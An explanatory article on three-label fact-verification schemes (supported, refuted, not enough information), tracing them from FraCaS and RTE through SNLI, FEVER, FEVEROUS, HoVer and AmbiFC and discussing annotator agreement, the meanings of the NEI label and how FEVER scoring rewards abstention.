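# Three-label fact verification schemes and whether to keep them consistent across datasets

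## What the three labels mean and where they came from

Claim verification means deciding, from a body of evidence, whether a claim is true. Journalists do this by hand, and researchers in natural language processing have been building programs to do it for more than a decade. They train and test these programs on datasets of claims that people have checked and labelled, and most of the datasets use the same three labels. *Supported* means the evidence gives sufficient reason to think the claim true, *refuted* means it gives sufficient reason to think the claim false, and *not enough information* (NEI) means it does neither.

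The label for the claim "The bakery on Mill Street opened in 1920" depends on the evidence. A newspaper cutting from May 1920 that reads "Mill Street's new bakery served its first customers on Monday" supports the claim. A town guide that lists "the Mill Street bakery, which opened in 1931" refutes it. If the evidence is a review that praises the bakery's rye bread and complains about the queue, the label is NEI (not enough information), because the review doesn't mention when the bakery opened.

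Each label describes how the claim relates to the evidence, not whether the claim is true. If the guide contains a misprint and the bakery did open in 1920, the claim is true but the guide still refutes it. NEI does not mean that the claim is partly true, since the bakery either opened in 1920 or did not, even if the review leaves out the date. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the programs never assess the evidence itself. Most treat a claim as true if it agrees with a source they assume is reliable, such as an encyclopedia or search results, so a program could score perfectly while repeating every error in Wikipedia.

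A full fact-checking program works in steps. Guo and colleagues begin with claim detection, which picks out statements worth checking, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases but not "water is wet". The program then retrieves evidence by searching a collection, perhaps Wikipedia or the web, and usually narrows the results to a few sentences. Finally, it reads the claim and the sentences together and chooses a label. Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, argues that programs should retrieve their evidence because human fact-checkers also find evidence before they label anything. Zerong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*, counted 156 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 that build or evaluate such systems. Of these, 144 predict a label but only 76 retrieve documents, so many published scores come from programs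 that were given their evidence.

### Yes, no and don't know

The problem of choosing a label is older than automated fact-checking. Researchers in textual inference study whether one statement follows from another, and in January 1996 the FraCaS project published a suite of 346 small problems that test this. Each has one or more premises and a question, and the usual answers are "Yes", "No" and "Don't know". For example, if no delegate finished the report, the answer to whether any delegate finished it on time is "No". If no delegate finished it *on time*, the answer to whether any delegate finished it at all is "Don't know", because someone may have finished late.

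The designers wanted problems with that third answer because people can tell that countless statements do not follow from a text, and a program that grasps meaning should be able to tell too. They also noticed that logic offers no general method for distinguishing a conclusion that has no proof from one whose proof the program has not found yet. They considered using only questions with a definite yes or no answer, and thought that acceptable as a start but too undemanding in the long run.

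MacCartney later made the suite machine-readable in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. He rewrote each question as a statement, so that each problem had the form of a claim with evidence, and sorted the answers into yes, no, unknown and undefined. For the 41 problems with answers such as "Not many" or "Yes, on one reading", he often had to use his own judgement. His sorting is an early case of a label mapping, a rule that turns one set of labels into another.

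The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, originally used two labels, YES and NO. YES meant that the text "entails" the hypothesis, and NO covered everything else. A text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser test than proof. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, objected that NO lumps together hypotheses that contradict the text and hypotheses that the text merely fails to establish. An optional 2007 pilot separated these cases by asking for YES, NO or UNKNOWN. According to the pilot's page, hosted by the Stanford NLP Group, the aim was to drive systems "to make more precise informational distinctions".

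In 2008 the three-way decision became the main task. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues) gives examples that could come from a fact-checking dataset today. In one, a news text reports that an admiral was in charge of the Russian navy when the submarine Kursk sank, and the hypothesis that he caused the disaster is labeled UNKNOWN. In another, the text reports that lower food prices have pushed inflation down, and the hypothesis "Food prices are on the increase" is labeled CONTRADICTION.

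Voorhees found that assessors agreed less often when they had to separate NO from UNKNOWN. Two assessors at the US standards institute NIST independently labelled all 800 pairs of the pilot and agreed on 83% of them, or 88% if NO and UNKNOWN are merged. With the first assessors' labels as the answer key, the top two competing programs swapped places. Voorhees recommended a bigger test set. She doubted that stricter annotation rules would help unless they captured something real about entailment, and called it unwise to "enforce some arbitrary definition in the name of consistency". She also raised the possibility of labelling every disputed pair UNKNOWN, which would have increased that label's share from 40% to 47%. The 2008 organisers instead had three people judge each pair and threw out the pairs on which they disagreed. In some of these, the annotators could not settle whether the hypothesis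 contradicted the text or only went beyond it. Discarding the disputed pairs gave clean labels but removed the hardest cases from the test set.

Work in this field relies on three measures. One is *accuracy*, the share of a program's answers that match the gold label, which is the label the annotators recorded as correct. In Voorhees's figures, accuracy pooled over all 9,600 answers in the pilot is 51%. It rises to 61% if NO and UNKNOWN count as one label.

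*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision (how often the program is right when it uses a label) with recall (the share of that label's cases it finds). The pooled answers have an F1 of 0.57 for YES, 0.54 for UNKNOWN and 0.11 for NO, since the programs caught only 12% of the contradictions. The macro-F1 is 0.40, well below the accuracy, because NO makes up only 9% of the test and errors on it barely lower accuracy.

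*Kappa* measures agreement between annotators, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. For the two NIST assessors, $p_o$ is 0.83 and $p_e$ is about 0.42, which gives a kappa of 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

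The inference datasets stayed small until *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, with 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The labels for these are entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the paper's examples of the three were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

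Bowman and colleagues saw that the boundary between neutral and contradiction depends on a convention. A sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both are assumed to describe the same event, but the two are neutral if they may describe different events. Both conventions cause problems. Without the assumption of a shared event, sentences rarely contradict each other unless one makes a sweeping generalisation. With it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". SNLI avoids most of this problem by having both sentences describe the same photographed scene, which is not possible when checking claims about the world. Even so, agreement was lowest for neutral, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

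| | Counterpart of supported | Counterpart of refuted | Counterpart of NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | Yes, 52% | No, 9% | Don't know, 27% |
| RTE pilot (2007) | YES, 51% | NO, 9% | UNKNOWN, 40% |
| RTE-4 (2008) | ENTAILMENT, 50% | CONTRADICTION, 15% | UNKNOWN, 35% |
| SNLI (2015) | entailment, about a third | contradiction, about a third | neutral, about a third |

The remaining 12% of FraCaS problems have complex answers. SNLI's labels are balanced because each worker had to write one caption for each label.

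### True, half true, false

The scheme also comes from journalists' ratings, which form a scale. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) defined the task as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. It also introduced the first small dataset for the task, built from the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4 and the American site PolitiFact. The two used different ratings, which Vlachos and Riedel aligned to five points: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false and false. They wanted programs to treat these as ordered grades.

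NEI has no position on such a scale, and it differs from half true. When the British chancellor George Osborne said that real household disposable income was rising, Channel 4 rated the claim half true. Income was up in 2012 compared with 2011, but down in the latest four quarters compared with the four before. There was plenty of evidence, and reasonable readings of it led to different conclusions.

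Vlachos and Riedel kept 106 of the 221 statements they examined. They dropped claims about causes, claims about the future, claims that did not concern facts, and claims whose verdicts relied on data not available online. They could have kept that last group with an NEI label. They also suggested that the final step, from evidence to verdict, could be a form of textual inference, except that a fact-checker has to find the text first.

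*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset built on Wikipedia, joined the two lines by requiring the program to find its own evidence and using the three labels from inference research. Zerong and colleagues surveyed 65 papers that introduced claim verification datasets between 2022 and early 2025. Most use supported, refuted and NEI. Seventeen use two labels, and the rest add others, such as "partially supported", "misleading" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The survey counts only label names, however, and datasets and programs use NEI to mean at least four different things.

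### Four readings of "not enough information"

On the *corpus reading*, nothing in a whole body of text settles the claim. For example, no document in the entire town archive gives the year the bakery opened. FEVER's instructions use this reading, with Wikipedia as the body of text. This is a strong statement and hard to check, since one overlooked page could disprove it.

The *passage reading* concerns only the evidence provided. The restaurant review does not settle when the bakery opened, even if the town guide gives the date. Evidence can be insufficient because it is off the subject or because it is related but lacks the decisive fact. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found that programs trained to recognise one kind of insufficient evidence do not reliably recognise another.

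Both readings depend on what the evidence leaves out, and researchers disagree about what can be concluded from an omission. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it, counts a claim as refuted only when the evidence explicitly contradicts it, never because the evidence fails to mention something. Without this rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a checking model confuses omission with contradiction and counts too many claims as false. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allows an exception where the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. For example, if a register lists every business that opened in the town in 1920 and the bakery is not in it, there is good reason to think the claim false, yet a strict application of the *LLMpedia* rule yields NEI. The exception seems right for registers and passenger lists, but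 few texts in fact-checking datasets are complete in this sense.

On the *unsettled reading*, the evidence bears directly on the claim but leaves it open. For example, a local history reports that one former owner remembered 1920 and another 1931, and that the surviving records don't settle which is right. Looking further may not help, because the answer may not be known. Medical evidence is often like this. Zerong and colleagues took 50 claims from HealthFC, a three-label dataset of health claims, each with several relevant sentences of evidence, and had two annotators relabel them with finer categories. One category, "undecided", covered evidence that was too limited, ambiguous or conflicting. Of the 25 claims that HealthFC had labelled NEI, one annotator judged 15 undecided and 7 at least partly refuted, and the other judged 17 undecided and 6 at least partly refuted. When evidence leans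 against a claim without being conclusive, the choice between refuted and NEI depends on how much evidence an annotator demands.

Unlike all of these, *abstention* describes the program, not the evidence. The program has the newspaper cutting from May 1920 but still outputs NEI because its confidence is low. Several entries in the 2007 pilot used UNKNOWN as a default, and one of them never answered NO. Such entries did very well on the pairs for which UNKNOWN was correct.

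Abstention is still common. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a small open language model on 293 claims from FEVER and two related datasets, using small evidence collections in which the right passages were easy to find. Their basic system answered NEI on 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of these. It abstained on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 it chose a definite label that an automatic validation rule changed to NEI. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country, the model found the sentence that refutes it and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to NEI.

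Some systems deliberately use the third label both when the system abstains and when the passage lacks enough evidence. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a study of short-video verification, uses a program that adds pieces of evidence until it has enough for a verdict, and outputs "insufficient" if it runs out first. The program produces the third label through this procedure instead of learning it as a category. This is sensible engineering, but users can't tell from the output whether the video lacked the evidence or the program failed to recognise it.

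## FEVER: the Wikipedia dataset that set the standard

Vlachos and Riedel's 2014 dataset had 106 claims, far too few to train a program on. Four years later Thorne and colleagues released FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which has 185,445 claims. They reached that size by having people write claims from Wikipedia instead of collecting them from journalists. About half of the claims are supported, a quarter are NEI and slightly fewer are refuted. In July 2018 the group opened the FEVER shared task, a competition on the dataset. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trace the field's now-dominant retrieve-then-label design to this competition.

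### Six ways to alter a claim

Annotators each saw one sentence from the introduction of a Wikipedia page, in its June 2017 version, and wrote short claims about the page's subject. The sentences came from about 50,000 pages: 5,000 of the most visited and the pages they linked to. Claims that only paraphrased the sentence would have been trivial to check, so annotators also had a "dictionary" containing the opening sentence of every page the source sentence linked to. Given a sentence listing India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China, one annotator wrote that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

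The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK. The last column shows what follows if that claim is true.

| Alteration | Example | If Obama toured the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK | false |
| Swap in something similar | Obama visited France | open |
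| Swap in something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | open |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London | open |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU | true |

Half of the alterations produce a claim that the original neither supports nor refutes, and many of FEVER's NEI claims presumably began this way. The alteration did not determine the label, though. Whoever labelled the claim had to check Wikipedia, which may well mention a trip to France.

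Annotators had trouble with some of the alterations. In trials, most struggled to negate a claim without just adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to highlight such claims and discourage them. Replacing a term with something dissimilar often produced nonsense, such as when an annotator replaced "truck" with "cat" in a claim about articulated trucks. According to Thorne, the labelling annotators flagged 12.4% of claims altered this way as ambiguous, compared with 5.5% of all claims, and the flagged claims did not enter the dataset. The remaining claims are short, averaging about nine words, and state plain facts that were not written to persuade anyone.

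### "Shakira is Canadian"

A second annotator labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from. The screen showed the introduction of the page about the claim's subject and text from the pages it linked to. The annotator could add the introduction of any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. To choose supported or refuted, the annotator had to mark the sentences that justified the label. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, saying that it is the country's most populous county.

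Thorne and colleagues told annotators to consider only the sentences they had selected, and to label a claim supported if they had "strong reason to believe the claim is true" and refuted if they had stronger reason to believe it false. The full guidelines in the appendix use "stronger" for both labels. This sets a lower bar for "supported", because evidence that merely leans towards a claim gives stronger reason to believe it than to disbelieve it, but not strong reason.

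Annotators also worked from a list of narrower rules, some of which they added after conferring with the organisers. Several rules depend on whether a property can have more than one value. A person has only one birthplace, so a sentence that names a different town refutes a claim about where they were born. People can have several jobs, so an article that opens by calling someone an actor doesn't refute the claim that he is a lawyer. To refute a claim that someone appeared in a film, annotators needed evidence that the person was born after the film's release or made their acting debut some years after it.

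The same rules apply to nationality as to jobs. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", Wikipedia has the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer". Thorne and colleagues wanted the claim labelled NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not use their own world knowledge. Most readers would take the sentence as a reason to think the claim false, but annotators needed more explicit evidence to refute it, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship.

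The rule has a good reason behind it. Thorne writes that annotators choose different labels because their backgrounds give them different knowledge, and that the problem is worse for refuted claims because a lack of evidence doesn't imply a contradiction. Asking everyone to err on the side of caution makes the labels more uniform. But the rule doesn't really keep world knowledge out. Annotators could use the fact that dual citizenship exists but had to ignore the fact that very few Colombian singers are also Canadian, though both are facts about the world. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the general guideline, since someone who had read only the sentence about Shakira would have fairly strong reason to believe the claim false.

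### Agreement, and evidence that people missed

Five annotators independently labelled each of 7,506 claims, 4% of the total. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss kappa, which allows for more than two annotators, was 0.6841. SNLI's annotators reached 0.70 on an easier task, since they were given the evidence. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, this kappa means that two annotators picked at random chose the same label about 80% of the time.

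Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 finished examples and judged 91.2% of them correct. Only four had the wrong label. In about 3% the claim was faulty, and in most of the other bad examples the label was right but the marked sentences did not justify it. This check is more reassuring about supported and refuted claims than about NEI claims, which have no marked sentences to read, so the only way to confirm the label is to search again.

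To measure how much evidence the annotators had missed, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the claims to "super-annotators", who were experienced and had no suggested time limit, and asked them to search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators had marked 72.36% of what the super-annotators found. Much of the shortfall is harmless because the missed sentences were redundant. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a super-annotator marked 34 sentences, mostly entries from a list of his films, though one would have been enough.

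Thorne's breakdown by claim is more worrying. For about 200 of the 2,079 claims in this exercise, the ordinary annotators found evidence that the super-annotators missed. In most of those cases the super-annotators, who were experts with no time limit, had chosen NEI even though Wikipedia contained evidence that settled the claim.

### Not in Wikipedia, or not found?

Misses like these matter because Thorne and colleagues reserve NEI for claims that could not be supported or refuted by "any amount of information in Wikipedia", which is the corpus reading of the label. Yet they advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim, and the interface showed only article introductions, so a fact that appeared only in a later section would never have been on the screen.

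The step-by-step instructions in the appendix set a weaker condition for NEI. Annotators who reached the end of the page without finding evidence were to press "Skip" and select NEI. Thorne's thesis likewise describes NEI as the label for claims with no matching evidence found. The appendix instructions also reserve NEI for claims that some other public source might settle. If no public source could, perhaps because the claim was vague or personal, annotators flagged the claim and it was removed from the dataset, so the unsettled reading of NEI rarely arises in FEVER.

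An NEI label in FEVER can therefore mean that Wikipedia has nothing on the matter, that it has something relevant but not decisive (as with Shakira), or that the annotator didn't find the relevant page. The dataset doesn't record which, because NEI claims come without evidence. Training a program to read evidence requires adding some for these claims, which Thorne and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia sentences.

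The competition turned up examples of the third case. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report that volunteers rechecked 618 claims by judging the evidence that the competing programs had submitted. They found 87 NEI claims that Wikipedia did settle, 44 of them supported and 43 refuted. Only three claims had wrongly been labelled supported or refuted. These figures don't give an error rate for the dataset, because the organisers deliberately favoured claims that many programs had got wrong. They do show that the errors were mostly claims labelled NEI because annotators had overlooked a page.

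Thorne and colleagues saw the same thing when they examined 961 wrong answers from their baseline, a simple program they built to show how hard the task was. In 210 of them, about 22%, the program had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed, but it got no credit because the scorer counts only recorded evidence. In five cases the new evidence contradicted the recorded evidence, sometimes because Wikipedia contradicts itself. For example, Pakistan had the 41st largest economy on one page and the 42nd on another.

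### How the scoring rewards "not enough information"

A program that gets the label right has not necessarily found a good reason for it, so Thorne and colleagues score the label and the evidence together. For each claim the program returns a label $\hat{y}$ and a set of sentences $\hat{E}$, of which the first five count. The annotators' label is $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the collection of evidence sets they recorded, each sufficient on its own. The score for the claim is

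$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ and } \left(y = \text{NEI} \text{ or } E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathbb{E}\right) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *FEVER score* is the share of all claims for which a program gets credit. For supported and refuted claims, the program needs the right label and at least one complete evidence set. For the Rodney King claim, it must return both sentences, with no partial credit for one. The score doesn't penalize irrelevant extra sentences, because Thorne and colleagues knew that their recorded evidence was incomplete. For NEI claims, the program needs only the right label.

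The test set in the 2018 paper has 3,333 claims with each label, so a program that always answers NEI scores 33.3%. The paper's baseline retrieved the five Wikipedia pages most similar in wording to the claim, picked the five most similar sentences from them and passed those to an inference model of the kind developed for SNLI. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims but often without the right evidence, so it scored 31.87%.

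The competition used a larger test set with the same balance of labels, and its organisers pointed out that answering NEI to every claim would score a third there too. Eight of the 23 teams scored less than that. One of them had an evidence recall of 0.01% and a label accuracy of 33.45%, as one would expect from a program that answers NEI almost every time. It scored 30.20% and finished four places above the official baseline, which scored 27.45%.

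The free third also inflates the scores of programs that do search. Suppose a program labels every claim perfectly whenever it has the evidence, and finds complete evidence for a share $r$ of the supported and refuted claims. The best FEVER score it can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,r$$

The five pages that the baseline retrieved held complete evidence for 55.3% of the supported and refuted claims. This capped its FEVER score at 70.2%, because the remaining third of the claims, labeled NotEnoughInfo, need no evidence. For the same reason, a program could score 50% while finding the evidence for only one in four of the supported and refuted claims.

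The rule can also reward abstaining. Suppose a program estimates a 60% chance that a claim is supported and a 40% chance that it is NEI. Suppose also that, if the claim is supported, there is only a 50% chance that the program's five sentences include a complete evidence set. Answering supported is the better choice for accuracy, but it earns 0.3 points on average, while answering NEI earns 0.4. A program tuned to maximise its FEVER score will learn to answer NEI in such cases, even though it rates supported as more likely.

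### Why not "true" and "false"?

Thorne and colleagues avoided these words because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. They expected programs developed on FEVER to be "portable to different textual sources", and the label names work for other sources, since a court record or a medical journal can also support a claim.

In his thesis, Thorne explains why the labels are looser than strict logical entailment. To prove a claim strictly, an annotator would need evidence for every background fact the proof relies on, then for the facts behind those, with no obvious place to stop. So FEVER's labels, like those in the RTE challenges, are based on what an ordinary reader would conclude.

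The supported and refuted labels carry over to a new source fairly easily, but NEI (not enough info) is harder to transfer. A dataset that checks claims against a single scientific abstract has to use NEI to mean that the abstract itself doesn't contain enough information to judge the claim.

### FEVEROUS changes its mind about Shakira

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) kept the three labels and widened the evidence from introductions to whole Wikipedia pages, including their tables. Its 87,026 claims are on average more than twice as long as FEVER's. One claim is that the Italian politician Roberto Fico received 57,119 votes in Naples in the 2018 general election. A table on his page gives 61,819, so the claim is refuted.

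All four people who made FEVER also worked on FEVEROUS, but the new dataset treats "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted. Aly and colleagues had come to find NEI "rather forced and unnatural" for this claim, because nothing in the article suggests that she might be Canadian. They told annotators in doubt to ask, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If the answer was yes, annotators were to label the claim refuted.

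This works because people expect an encyclopedia to mention a second nationality if there is one, much as they expect a register to list every business. Aly and colleagues accept that the label now depends partly on what an annotator expects to find on a Wikipedia page. They tried to limit this with another Shakira example. If the evidence is that she was diagnosed with diabetes at the age of ten, a doctor might reject the claim that she has type II. Since ordinary readers wouldn't have that medical knowledge, the label is NEI.

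They also closed the loophole in the scoring by requiring evidence for NEI claims. Annotators had to mark the most relevant evidence for these claims too, and a program must return that evidence to get the point. NEI claims make up 19% of the test set, so a program that always answers NEI can score at most 19%. But they did not solve the problem of missed evidence. An annotator who reached ten minutes on a claim had to stop and submit it as NEI, so under the annotation rules the label also covers claims whose evidence was not found in time.

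Agreement was slightly lower than for FEVER, with a kappa of 0.65. Aly and colleagues found that most of the disagreement came from annotators finding different evidence. Kappa for the label was 0.92 when two annotators had marked identical evidence and 0.11 when their evidence had nothing in common. In a third of the disagreements between pairs of annotators, one of them had chosen NEI, although only 5% of claims have that label.

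Programs had more trouble with NEI than people did. When Aly and colleagues gave a classifier the annotators' evidence, it reached an F1 of 0.89 on supported claims, 0.87 on refuted claims and 0.34 on NEI claims, for a macro-F1 of 0.70. Their full baseline, which had to find the evidence itself, got both the label and the evidence right for 18% of the test claims.

### What programs score on FEVER now

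The winning team in 2018 had a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%. Thorne's updated pipeline replaced each part of the old baseline with a newer neural network and reached a FEVER score of 69.13%. In 2023, DeHaven and Scott's *BEVERS* used the same three steps of finding pages, choosing sentences and picking a label, tuned each one carefully, and achieved the best results until then. *CFEVER* (2024), which presents a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER, reports that BEVERS has a label accuracy of 80.24% on FEVER.

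That is close to the 80% or so of cases in which two FEVER annotators would have chosen the same label. The comparison is rough, because the test set is balanced and the sample used to measure agreement probably was not. Still, at this level it becomes hard to tell whether a better program is reading the evidence more accurately or is only better at predicting what a particular annotator found in three minutes.

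Large language models raise a different difficulty, because they could label many FEVER claims from memory. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, very probably had Wikipedia in its training data. *ContextClaim* (2026) tested it on FEVER's 6,666 supported and refuted claims, leaving out the NEI claims. The model labelled 88.70% correctly from the claim alone and 89.34% with a summary of relevant Wikipedia text, a gain of about 43 claims.

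Some labels can also be predicted from the wording of the claims alone. Aly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a much smaller model, shown only the claims, reached about 62% on FEVER's three labels, where guessing would give 33%. On FEVEROUS, a model shown only the claims reached 58%, where guessing would give 56%. A result of 89% on FEVER with two labels and no evidence requirement is not comparable with 80% on three labels, and neither is comparable with a FEVER score.

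Removing the NEI claims also removes the hardest part of the test for current programs. Pavlíček and colleagues, whose small open model abstained on claims it had the evidence for, reran it on the same claims but had it search full collections (about twenty million passages for Wikipedia) instead of a few dozen passages. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points across their three datasets. On the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those labelled NEI. A program searching a collection that large will nearly always retrieve something that resembles an answer, and it may mistake a related sentence for a decisive one. It may also find a decisive sentence that the annotator never saw. FEVER's scoring counts a verdict based on either sentence as an error.

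## HoVer and AmbiFC: two responses to disagreement between annotators

FEVER and FEVEROUS tried to separate refuted from NEI by giving annotators better rules. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) tried the same with harder claims and collected all three labels. Its annotators could not consistently tell refuted from NEI, so it merged the two into "not supported".

HoVer has 26,171 claims, each of which takes evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles to check. Crowd workers wrote the claims from question-answer pairs in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each draw on two articles. To make a claim harder, they replaced a name with a description from another article. In one claim about a racing driver, "Patrick Carpentier" became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so a checker first has to find out who that was. Workers and automatic tools then altered many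 of the claims, much as FEVER's annotators had.

### Did Christian Bale make another film in 2010?

Five workers labelled each claim using only the supporting articles they were shown, so NEI in HoVer means that those articles do not settle the claim. Jiang and colleagues told workers deciding between refuted and NEI to choose refuted only if the claim could not possibly be true given the paragraphs, and NEI if it could still be true. This is a far stricter test for refuted than the one in FEVEROUS, which was whether the claim would mislead a reader.

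One of their examples is the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". The evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. The right label is NEI, because Bale may have starred in more than one film that year, and the evidence would have to rule out all of them to refute the claim. A hurried reader would choose refuted because "English" clashes with "American".

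The caution pays off here, because the claim is true. Bale starred in *The Fighter*, which came out in 2010 and whose director, David O. Russell, is American. (*The Dark Knight* actually came out in 2008, but that slip doesn't affect the label.)

HoVer makes claims harder by having workers replace names with descriptions, which produces many cases like this. Each replacement adds a clause to the claim, and evidence can contradict one clause without refuting the whole claim. Other cases are hard because they depend on what knowledge annotators are allowed to use. One claim places two colleges in Pennsylvania, while the articles put them in Vermont and Illinois. Refuting it requires knowing that neither state is in Pennsylvania. Under HoVer's rules, annotators can use common sense but not encyclopedic knowledge, and it isn't obvious which of the two this is.

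Jiang and colleagues kept a claim if at least three of its five workers chose the same label, and discarded 2,222 claims whose votes split two, two and one. Kappa on the remaining claims was 0.63, close to FEVEROUS's 0.65. But when another annotator labeled 100 claims, only 63% of the new labels matched the majority. With refuted and NEI merged, 90% matched, so 27 of the 37 mismatches were between those two labels.

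The 63% is lower than expected from the kappa. With three labels, a kappa of 0.63 means that two workers picked at random agreed at least 75% of the time, and a majority label should be easier to match than one colleague's. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine points, which is slightly too small to explain the gap. The selection of workers may explain the rest. Jiang and colleagues admitted only people who scored 80% on a quiz, and dropped anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 82%. This produces a group with a shared convention that an outsider may not follow.

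Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure whether programs can find evidence scattered over several articles, and merging the labels did little to interfere with that. A simple search that returned 100 articles per claim found all the necessary ones for 80% of the claims that needed two articles, but for only 15% of those that needed four. Their best program found the evidence and chose the right label for about 15% of claims, while people managed 81% on a sample.

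The merged label, though, doesn't test whether a program can tell a false claim from an unproven one. One set of HoVer articles describes Tom Dey, the American director of *Shanghai Noon*, and the actor Roger Yuan, who "appeared in" the film. HoVer labels a claim that the director is Danish "not supported", and does the same for a claim that Yuan "starred in" the film. The articles clearly contradict the first claim, but the second could still be true. A program can label both correctly just by noticing that they don't match the articles.

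### Keeping every vote

Unlike HoVer, *AmbiFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė et al., 2024), which two of FEVER's creators, Thorne and Vlachos, worked on, kept the disagreement between annotators. Its claims come from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions from people's web searches, which crowd workers rephrased as statements. FEVER's claim writers had just read a sentence of Wikipedia, but the people who typed these questions did not know the answers, so their wording often fits the evidence badly.

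AmbiFC pairs 10,722 claims with passages of up to 20 sentences, each from the Wikipedia page that BoolQ gives as the source of the answer. Two annotators first judged whether a passage supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral, which is AmbiFC's name for NEI. If either chose supported or refuted, three more people judged the passage, so these passages have at least five votes and the rest have only two. To estimate how often two neutral votes would hide disagreement, Glockner and colleagues drew random pairs of votes from the passages with at least five. In 0.9% of draws overall, both votes were neutral although other annotators had disagreed, but this rose to as much as 20.9% for passages that annotators had found unclear. The researchers therefore excluded from their experiments passages that had only neutral votes but that someone had marked as relevant to the claim.

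AmbiFC measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows the number of annotators to vary. Alpha was 0.488 for whole passages. Annotators could also flag their own doubts. Among passages with at least five votes, alpha was 0.553 where nobody had raised a doubt and 0.206 where somebody had. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of how to trace unsupported statements in model-written text, reports a similar pattern, with alpha falling to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was unsure. Carelessness explains little of AmbiFC's disagreement, since a review of about 5% of the annotation work found departures from the guidelines in only about 3% of the work reviewed.

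Instead of picking a winner, AmbiFC gives each pair of claim and passage a *soft label*, which is the share of votes for each of the three labels. If $n_l$ of the $n$ annotators chose label $l$, its share is

$$y_l = \frac{n_l}{n}$$

Four of the published examples show how the votes fall.

| Claim | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | Most adults have four, but fewer or more is possible | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
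| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | They match British coins in size and weight, and some circulate in Britain | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| You cannot have a skunk as a pet | Keeping one is legal in Britain without a licence | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | These turtles spend the winter at the bottom of ponds or shallow lakes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The disagreement in every row has a reasonable explanation. "Can be used" may mean that a shopkeeper would take the coin or that the law allows it. The skunk claim doesn't name a country. The turtle claim raises the same problem as "Shakira is Canadian", because the passage never mentions the ocean. Four of the six annotators thought the list of ponds and lakes ruled out the ocean, and two did not.

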